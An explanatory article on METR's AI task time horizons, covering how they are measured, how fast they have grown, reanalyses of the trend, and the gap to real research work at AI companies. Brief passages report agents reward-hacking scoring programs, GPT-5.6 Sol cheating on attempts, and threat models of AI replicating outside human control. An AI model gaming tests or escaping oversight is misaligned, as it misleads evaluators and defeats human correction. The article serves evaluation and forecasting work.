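# AI task time horizons as evidence for both AI timelines and loss-of-control risk

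## What is a time horizon, and which two questions is it used to answer?

A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they take people. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a computer's command line. It runs in a loop, taking an action and reading the result before taking the next action. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour, its testers predict it will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

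The best-known horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research; Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), a research nonprofit that published its first horizons in March 2025 and has added new models since. Forecasters use these horizons to estimate when AI systems will take over the work of AI research. People who assess the safety of new models use them to judge whether those models could escape human control.

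Researchers usually track AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, but models now reach top marks on each new benchmark so quickly that its scores cannot show a long trend. To address this, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human time as a common scale. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had suggested in 2023 that a general AI could be rated by how long human experts would need to match it, and Kwa and colleagues at METR turned that suggestion into a measurement. On their scale, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

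### From one task to a curve

One of METR's tasks is to write a short program that converts supplied data files from one format to another. Whoever does the task has to infer the conversion rules from examples of the same kind of data in the second format. METR rates this task at 56 minutes.

Most such ratings come from paying people to do the work. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and had them work in the same computing environment as the agents. It paid them a bonus for succeeding and another for beating their colleagues' times. Kwa and colleagues then discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times (multiply n times together, then take the n-th root), because one very slow worker distorts it less than an ordinary average. METR estimates that an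 ordinary average would have been about 25% higher. For 21 of the 169 tasks, they had no usable human time and relied on researchers' estimates.

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. A program in the test environment scored each attempt, and Kwa and colleagues converted every score to success or failure. They did not use the time the agent took in the calculation.

A single task reveals little, but the first task set ran from one second of human time to 30 hours, and agents succeeded less often as the human time grew. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues described that decline with a logistic curve:

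p(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each agent, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

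Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon more generally. They write p(t) for an agent's chance of success on tasks that take humans time t, and assume that p(t) always falls as t grows. The horizon at success rate q is then p⁻¹(q), the task time at which the agent's chance of success is q. They also note that a model's release date plays no part in the fit. METR computes each horizon before plotting it against the date, so the formula does not produce the steep rise in horizons over the years.

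### Claude Opus 4.5, worked through

In December 2025 METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures determine the whole curve that METR fits to the model's success rate by task length.

Shortening a task from 289 minutes to 27 divides its length by 10.7, which is about 3.4 halvings. The chance of success rises from 50% to 80%, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1. Each halving therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. Applying that rule to five tasks that Kwa and colleagues describe gives the following predictions.

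| Task | Human time | Predicted success, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds | 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 96% |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 88% |
| Write the data-conversion program | 56 minutes | 72% |
| Speed up a financial testing tool by writing code for a graphics processor | 8 hours | 43% |

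The last column gives the curve's values for a typical task of each length, not Opus 4.5's results on these particular tasks. The values fall gradually as tasks get longer. The model has a nearly even chance of completing an eight-hour task, which is 480 times as long as the one-minute lookup, but it also has roughly a one-in-four chance of failing a task of under an hour.

The same arithmetic gives a strange result at high reliability. A 99% success rate means odds of 99:1, which is about 11.3 halvings from the 50% point and shrinks 289 minutes to roughly seven seconds. Nobody has measured this figure. It is extrapolated along a curve whose shape METR chose for simplicity, and METR does not report 99% horizons. METR (2026), a January note by one of the original study's main authors, explains why. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each band of task length,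 and the whole first set had about 170. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The 80% figure has a milder form of the same problem. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. When a new model begins to solve some very long tasks, its curve flattens, and the point where it crosses 80% can move towards shorter tasks even though the model is no worse at them. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but, as The Decoder noted, scored about the same as older models at 80%. Its 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared with four to six times shorter for the models in the original study.

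METR also gave the headline number a wide margin, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Both figures come from the original task set, TH1. In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with a larger set, TH1.1, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the re-estimated horizons all changed somewhat (METR, 2026).

### What the number does not mean

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, corrects several misreadings of time horizons. The most common is to think that a model with a two-hour horizon can work unattended for two hours. The two hours refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and need to look up less. Adding more work does not necessarily make a task longer either. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour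 task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. METR's idea of a long task is work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

A horizon also does not cover all intellectual work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. For example, according to the January note, Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

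An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do anyone's job. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project, and its tasks, unlike most jobs, come with clear instructions and a program that can grade the answer. Some work is also worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, far above the success rate used for the headline figure.

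The 50% in a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR examined how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore depends partly on which tasks a model can do and partly on how reliably it does each one.

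In the broadest misreading of the trend, many readers of the 2025 study concluded that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to replace most workers, was five years away. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* traces this to one sentence in the study's summary. Readers overlooked two conditions in that sentence, which says that within five years AI could automate many tasks that take people a month, but only software tasks, and only if the results carry over to real work.

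### Two questions for one number

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level that draws the most attention is the automation of AI research, because a system that can do the research could help build its own successor. METR's measurement suits this question better than most benchmarks because, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), METR chose its tasks to indicate what kinds of work agents could do to assist AI research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin disputes that judgement in *Against the METR graph*. He thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or threaten human survival.

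Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against their overseers' wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Assessing how likely this is requires distinguishing a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it can. For example, a system that could copy itself to outside computers but never tries has the capability to do so but not the propensity.

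The time horizon measures only capability, and METR's procedure removes some evidence about propensity. METR's reviewers check the runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent games the scoring program without doing the task, and correct the scores where necessary. These runs are evidence of how the agent behaves when it can take a shortcut, but they affect the time horizon only through the corrected scores.

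Capability still matters a great deal in judging loss-of-control risk, since a system cannot escape its overseers if it lacks the ability to, whatever its tendencies. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) described its pre-release assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which were meant to establish how far new or near-future models pose catastrophic risks. It planned to base such assessments partly on capability tests and extrapolation, which forecasters also use.

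Time horizons have been used for both purposes from the start. Kwa and colleagues opened their 2025 study with the danger of AI that replicates and adapts "outside human control", and ended it by extending the trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees need about that long to become useful, and partly because they could not rule out that such a system would be able to cause catastrophic harm. Their central estimate for reaching that horizon, around mid-2029, was therefore both a forecast of economic importance and a warning. The public has used the chart in both ways too. Nguyen and Fithian report that newspapers compared it to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and that it helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US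 senator Bernie Sanders.

In November 2026 METR published two reports that addressed the first question directly. One examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers still controlled the process, but the findings raised the worry that safety measures might not keep pace if AI systems began to improve themselves. The other report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented evaluations of publicly available models as evidence on the acceleration of AI research.

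The safety question has also shaped the data forecasters use. METR does not measure every important model, and it says it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. After the May 2026 update, its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A forecaster who fits a trend line to it is therefore using a sample that METR selected partly to assess safety risks.

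## How fast has the horizon grown, and how firm is the figure?

Researchers usually state the speed of the trend as a doubling time, the time the frontier horizon takes to double. To find it, Kwa and colleagues took twelve frontier models from 2019 to early 2025 and plotted each one's horizon, h, against the day its developer announced it, d. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log h = a + b · d

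Each doubling of the horizon h adds log 2 to log h, so the doubling time is log 2 divided by b, the slope of the fitted line. It came to 207 days, or about seven months. To see how much this figure depended on their choice of tasks, the researchers randomly resampled task families, tasks and attempts from their own data 10,000 times and refitted the line each time. The doubling time was between 166 and 240 days in 95% of the resamples.

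That range is narrow, about 19% either way, although the horizon of any one model could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The range is still narrow because the models share their errors. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a task set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon at once. This moves the whole line up but leaves its slope about the same, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the height of any single point.

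This works for errors that stretch all horizons in the same proportion. An error confined to long tasks instead tilts the trend line, because long tasks strongly affect the estimated horizons of recent models and barely affect GPT-4's. Much of the argument about the trend since 2025 concerns errors that could tilt the line.

As a check in the original study, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real faults in open-source software, for which engineers had estimated how long each repair should take. For models from 2024, the doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. The difference may come from the time estimates, which were made for an engineer who already knows the code. This may shorten the estimates for easy tasks more than for hard ones. Early models, which solve only easy tasks, would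 then get horizons that are too short, making later growth look faster than it was.

Other checks moved the result less. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, and changing how the tasks were weighted or the line was fitted made little difference. However, OpenAI's o3, the newest model in the study, lay further above the line than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006), and Kwa and colleagues said that growth in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster than the long-run average.

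### A new task set and a faster trend

METR's January 2026 task set, TH1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170 in TH1. METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or an agent could easily game the task. The added tasks came from the same pool as most of the originals but had not passed METR's quality checks in time for the first study. METR then re-ran 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. It did not re-run the oldest ones, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its long-run trend line for TH1.1 uses their TH1 values.

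| Models from | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with TH1 values before 2023 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

On both task sets, growth is faster when measured from a later starting year. TH1.1 also gives faster growth than TH1 from either of the later starting years. The 89-day figure, which forecasters often quote, is the least secure in the table because it covers the shortest period and METR published no interval for it.

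The change between the two columns came from small shifts at both ends of the series. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while Claude Opus 4.5, released about two years later, rose from 289 minutes to 320. Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks, a doubling every 4.8 months, and 89 times as long on the new tasks, a doubling every 3.8 months.

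METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so follow a slightly different trend. It also warned against being reassured that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, falls within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Only about a third of the tasks in TH1.1 were new, so the two estimates should have agreed more closely than the interval suggests, yet the new one is a fifth lower.

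METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. Across the tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them. METR concluded that the software explained a fairly small share of the overall change. But Sonnet 4.5's figure rose by a third on the same tasks, which suggests that estimates for single models are imprecise.

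The weakest part of TH1.1 is its long tasks. It has more than twice as many as TH1, which tightened the estimates for strong models. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central value. But METR had human working times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. On TH1, it had human working times for 6 of 14.

Cost is probably one reason some human completion times are estimated rather than measured. The first study used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours, and people failed about half of their attempts at tasks longer than a minute. The estimates can affect the growth trend because they fall among the tasks that determine a recent model's horizon. If they had doubled Opus 4.5's horizon and left GPT-4's unchanged, correcting them would lengthen the doubling time between those two models from 3.8 months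 to 4.5. Growth would still be faster than the seven-month doubling time in the original study.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, testers need tasks on which it usually fails. By early 2026 METR was running short of such tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most tasks in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

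Lee reports that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month. This was twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit on the estimate. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

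The fitting procedure matters more when a model solves most of the tasks. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep when the data are thin. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note of that month on its modelling assumptions. The penalty flattens the curve. For a model that solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% success only at task lengths well beyond most of the set, so too strong a penalty inflates the horizons of the best models in particular.

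On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Beyond that point, the formula's estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

Strong models also made individual attempts harder to score. In June 2026, METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not regard the figures as robust. Each method has a bias. Counting a cheat as a failure treats the model as unable to do a task that it may have been able to do honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempt out shrinks the sample, and if models cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest, the remaining tasks are too easy.

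These choices matter so much because the fitted curves are shallow. On Opus 4.5's curve, doubling the task length lowers the success rate only from 60% to 50%. So if a tenth of a model's attempts at tasks near its horizon turn from successes into failures, its horizon drops by about half.

By September, METR was relying on far fewer but harder tests for at least some of its work. Its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 before release consisted of five tasks (METR 2026), while a full horizon estimate uses more than two hundred. One task was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another was to evaluate a set of conceptual arguments. METR had ten business days of access and aimed to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Such tests can provide some information about a model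 too capable for the old suite, but they do not produce a horizon estimate to plot on the chart.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published results on TH2, a new task set that addresses the ceiling of the original one. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. On tasks with answers that a program can check, the horizon kept growing exponentially, with a reported doubling time of about 3.6 months.

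That is roughly 110 days, slower than TH1.1's 89 days since 2024 but faster than its 131 days since 2023. It almost equals the 109 days that the original task set gave for models from 2024 onwards. The close match is partly luck, since each figure depends on where its trend line starts and which models it includes. TH2 reaches well past the old ceiling, and growth there has not collapsed. If the fast growth of early 2026 had come only from models nearing the top of TH1.1's range, harder tasks should have slowed the rate much more.

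METR's original 2025 study found a doubling time of seven months. Newsroom America wrongly attributes a four-month doubling time to that study's chart, but four months is closer to what TH1.1 showed for the years after 2023.

The update covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. METR also gave them judgment tasks, on which they did much worse than on coding. The report by Kinniment and colleagues includes a section of robustness checks and appendices on difficulty estimation and horizon diagnostics. Its title describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, which is a fair description of the whole record since January.

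TH2 has the same difficulty because longer tasks are harder to time. The tasks that extend it beyond the old range have estimated rather than measured human times, as did most of the long tasks in TH1.1. Timing enough people on a month-long task would be expensive, and many of them would fail. Extending the range therefore makes the results depend more on someone's judgment of how long the work would take.

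Some people have tried to use other benchmarks to estimate horizons above the ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, describes a rule of thumb in which about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. It also reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The essay is sceptical of such figures as a guide to real work.

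Todd's figure is a reasonable but indirect estimate of the horizon. The rule's link between index and horizon comes from models that METR could measure, and using it for models that METR could not measure means assuming the link still holds. Under this rule, an index score that is five points too high doubles the estimated horizon.

### What the reanalyses change

Outside researchers have mostly reworked METR's data, and their most important question concerns the scale itself. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, so going from two minutes to four counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight. In an October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted splines, which are smooth curves joined from short pieces, to the relation between human time and difficulty for AI. They found it nearly flat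 between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly any harder for a model than one that takes two minutes.

To see why this matters, write the success rate with a general difficulty function f in place of log t:

p(success) = σ( A − f(t) )

Here A is the model's ability, and the 50% horizon is the task time at which f(t) equals A. A small gain in ability moves the horizon only a little where f is steep, but a long way where f is flat. A model can therefore go from a two-minute to a thirty-minute horizon, almost four doublings, while improving only slightly. Growth across that range reflects the shape of f as much as improvement in the models.

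On TH1.1, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes. According to Lee, OpenAI's o1, from that December, had a horizon of 40 minutes. That is three doublings in about seven months, which shortens the doubling time since 2024. Most of this growth lies inside the flat range, so if Nguyen and Fithian are right, it probably explains part of the 89-day figure.

The horizon doubled three more times in just under a year, from 40 minutes for o1 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or about once every four months. Both models sit above the flat range. Two models cannot establish a trend, but they do show that recent growth was fast on the part of the scale that Nguyen and Fithian's result does not affect.

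Other critics accept the measured horizons but dispute the shape of the growth curve. A February 2026 paper argued for a non-exponential reading of the same data. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The main alternatives are logistic growth, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, and superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

METR defends the exponential on two grounds. Its 2025 study compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves, and the exponential fitted far better than the others. And it has seen no sign of growth slowing down, without which a logistic curve cannot say much. The reason is in the formula. A logistic curve for the horizon is

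h(d) = K / (1 + e^(−r(d − m)))

where K is the level at which growth stops, r is the initial growth rate and m is the date of the midpoint. Long before the midpoint this is almost exactly K · e^(r(d − m)), a plain exponential. A ceiling of ten hours with an early midpoint and a ceiling of ten years with a late one can produce the same early points. The data then fix the growth rate and leave K open, so small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

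This is a good argument against claims to have found the ceiling but a weaker one for the exponential, because early points that cannot reveal a ceiling cannot rule one out either. An exponential and a curve that later levels off would both fit well so far. METR's comparison of curve shapes also stopped with the models of March 2025. In its estimates since then, the doubling time is shorter when the fit starts in a later year, which is hard to reconcile with one constant rate from 2019 onwards. The horizon may have moved to a faster exponential around 2024, or it may be growing superexponentially. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale, as in the flat range. A couple of years of data, with intervals this wide, are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

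The most recent reanalysis deals with the human times. METR treats the working time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on two or three people, or on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post of 29 November on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time. It came out like this:

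- The confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%.
- Taking account of the attempts in which people failed, which METR discards, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than they should have been, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

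The last result follows from the others. If every human time is wrong by a factor of k, every horizon is also wrong by a factor of k, so log h shifts by log k for all models and the slope does not change. The correction for failed attempts differs between models, but it barely changes the slope, because the difference between raising a horizon by 28% and raising it by 47% is only about a fifth of a doubling.

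A 2.3-fold error in the level equals 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. It therefore matters a lot for judging what today's models can do, but much less for predicting when models will reach a given horizon, provided that growth continues at the same rate.

METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that the public data cannot test. ErnestScribbler raised this possibility and has asked METR for the data needed to test it. If METR did this, its times are too short for hard tasks by a larger margin than for easy ones. Recent horizons would then be too low compared with early ones, and true growth would be faster than METR's figure. Estimated times that are too long for the hardest tasks would have the opposite effect. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so the under-10% result supports METR's slope only against the errors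 that ErnestScribbler could test.

METR's position has largely stayed the same. It is confident that growth is rapid and exponential, more cautious about individual models, and open about how its results depend on the choice of tasks. It has changed its task set twice and corrected its own fitting mistake. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policy readers, mentions that one of the original study's authors has replied to critics of the method and thinks the central findings withstand the criticism. The reanalyses support the claim that horizons have grown quickly and steadily, but they give much less support to precise estimates of the current horizon.

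### How much of this is firm

The finding of rapid growth is firm, and it holds across alternative task sets, different success rates and corrections for human times. Even METR's slowest estimate, a doubling every 207 days, means the horizon more than triples each year, and every later estimate is faster.

The exact rate is much less certain, and small differences in doubling time compound quickly. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year. At 131 days it grows sevenfold, at 3.6 months tenfold, and at 89 days seventeenfold. All four doubling times come from METR's own measurements, over different periods and on different tasks. Extending the trend for two years gives growth factors from about 13 to nearly 300, even if the trend lasts.

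The current time horizon is the least certain quantity METR publishes. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and TH1.1 could not give a reliable figure for the stronger models that followed. TH2 extends the range but relies more on estimated human times. Growth has not slowed so far, but the data are not enough to determine whether it is exponential or where it might stop.

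## Does a long horizon on tests mean long work without supervision?

Every horizon so far describes how agents do on METR's own tasks. Forecasts of automated research and judgments about loss of control both depend on what agents can do on work that nobody designed as a test. The tasks that agents can finish alone in such work appear to be much shorter. How much shorter depends on whose working time is used to measure task length and what success rate the work requires.

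### How METR's tasks differ from work

In its original study, METR named five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. Witkin builds the first part of his critique on them:

- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgments.
- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require it to be sparing with a limited resource.
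- Few tasks punish a single mistake, partly because punishing tasks would make it more expensive to time people.
- The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

Unlike most real work, METR's tasks also require no history with a project. Lee points out that a workplace task often connects to other tasks, its goal can shift while people work on it, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

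Automatic scoring matters most because developers also train models on tasks that can be scored automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. According to Newsroom America, this has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It works less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A test of checkable tasks therefore measures models on the kind of work they have been trained on most.

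A developer could also train a model specifically for the test. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of TH1, noted that only 14 of TH1's tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. It suggested that a developer could get those successes by training on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems. METR's later task sets have more long tasks, which weakens this objection, but the tasks must still be ones that a program can grade.

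Witkin's best evidence comes from METR's own data. METR scored its tasks of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness factors", features that make a task more like real work. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the study's main result. However, the figure describes models from early 2025, and the messier tasks may also be longer, which would lower success rates anyway. The result is good evidence that the horizon overstates performance on realistic tasks, but it does not show that performance on them is growing more slowly.

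He also objects to how METR timed people. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, used about three successful times per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. Bonuses partly offset that incentive. Suppose a task takes people four hours on average and pays $100 an hour. Succeeding earns a $200 bonus (half the hourly rate times the average time), and being fastest earns another $400. Someone who is fastest at three hours makes $900, while someone who succeeds in six hours makes $800. People who expect to be fastest therefore have a reason to hurry, but those who don't still gain $100 from each extra hour. If the recorded times are too long, every horizon would be too long as well, by an amount nobody has measured.

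Some models may also have seen the answers, and a model that remembers a solution scores the same as one that works it out. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the METR collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in TH1, have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used and found that eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks.

### What happens inside the companies

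Most of these objections don't apply to tasks that researchers give agents during their own work, since nobody wrote those tasks to suit a scoring program. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported how its agents did on such tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, left out those with uncertain outcomes, and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once.

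In November OpenAI published an update under the same main title, *Research acceleration*. The first two rows below show success rates from that update for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

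The horizons come from drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates, with each band of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. They are rough because two points determine such a curve exactly, leaving no data to check its shape, and because the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the table.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are misleading. He puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. He also used the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict their 80% horizons on METR's tasks. The predictions were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, or roughly nine hours and six hours. By the same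 standard, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI's own success rates roughly support Naam's 16 minutes. The exact match with the table is a coincidence, because Naam first adjusted the data in the agents' favour to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and the table's figures don't include that adjustment. The nine minutes for Google is Naam's reading of a chart that covers a single period, so it can't show growth.

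The ratios are less certain than the two horizons because Naam compared the horizons with predictions instead of measurements. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Compared with that horizon, the gaps shrink to factors of 15 and 27, though Mythos Preview comes from a different company. Both company horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found success rates nearly flat. If the companies' tasks behave the same way, a small change in success rates could change the 80% horizon several-fold.

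Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted. The 80% horizon in the table also grew slowly, by less than a third in seven months. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The 50% horizon grew faster than the 80% horizon because success rates improved proportionally more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. How fast the gap is growing therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

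For work without supervision, the stricter success rate is more relevant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart. A model near the limit of what the test can measure at a 50% success rate still has plenty of room to improve at 80%, and more at 95%. In his view, a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliability at all.

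### What could explain the gap

Part of the gap may come from whose working time sets the task lengths. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. OpenAI defines its task lengths only as the estimated time "a human" would take. If it has its own researchers in mind, a task it rates at one hour might count as ten hours on METR's scale. That would cut Naam's factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four. At METR's latest doubling time, the remaining gap amounts to six or seven months of progress, compared with about a year and a half for the full gap. Ten is the top of the range, though, so the correction is probably smaller.

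Ambiguous and impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon most. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its tests, but a researcher may give an agent a vague request or a problem with no solution. If a tenth of the tasks behind OpenAI's October figures were impossible, success on the possible ones would be 51% and 39% instead of 46% and 35%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. Naam's adjustment already accounts for such tasks in OpenAI's figures, so they cannot also explain the 33-fold gap that remains.

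OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The success rates understate the agents' progress if researchers now hand over harder problems of the same length, but overstate what agents could do with all of the work if researchers still keep the most difficult problems for themselves. Researchers can also interrupt an agent that might have recovered without help, whereas METR's agents work through each task undisturbed.

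A task's length is also a poor guide to whether agents can do it in real work. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Between August and October, the rates were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If the classifier misses some of these mistakes, OpenAI's success rates are too high.

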